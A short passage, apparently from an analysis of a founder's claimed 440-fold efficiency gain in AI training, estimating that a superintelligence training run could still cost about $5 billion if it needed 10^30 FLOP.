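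Passing any of these tests would support the founder's claimed gain over other methods, but the compute requirement would be as uncertain as before. Even with a 440-fold gain, the final run alone would cost about $5 billion if superintelligence needed 10³⁰ FLOP with today's methods instead of 10²⁸.
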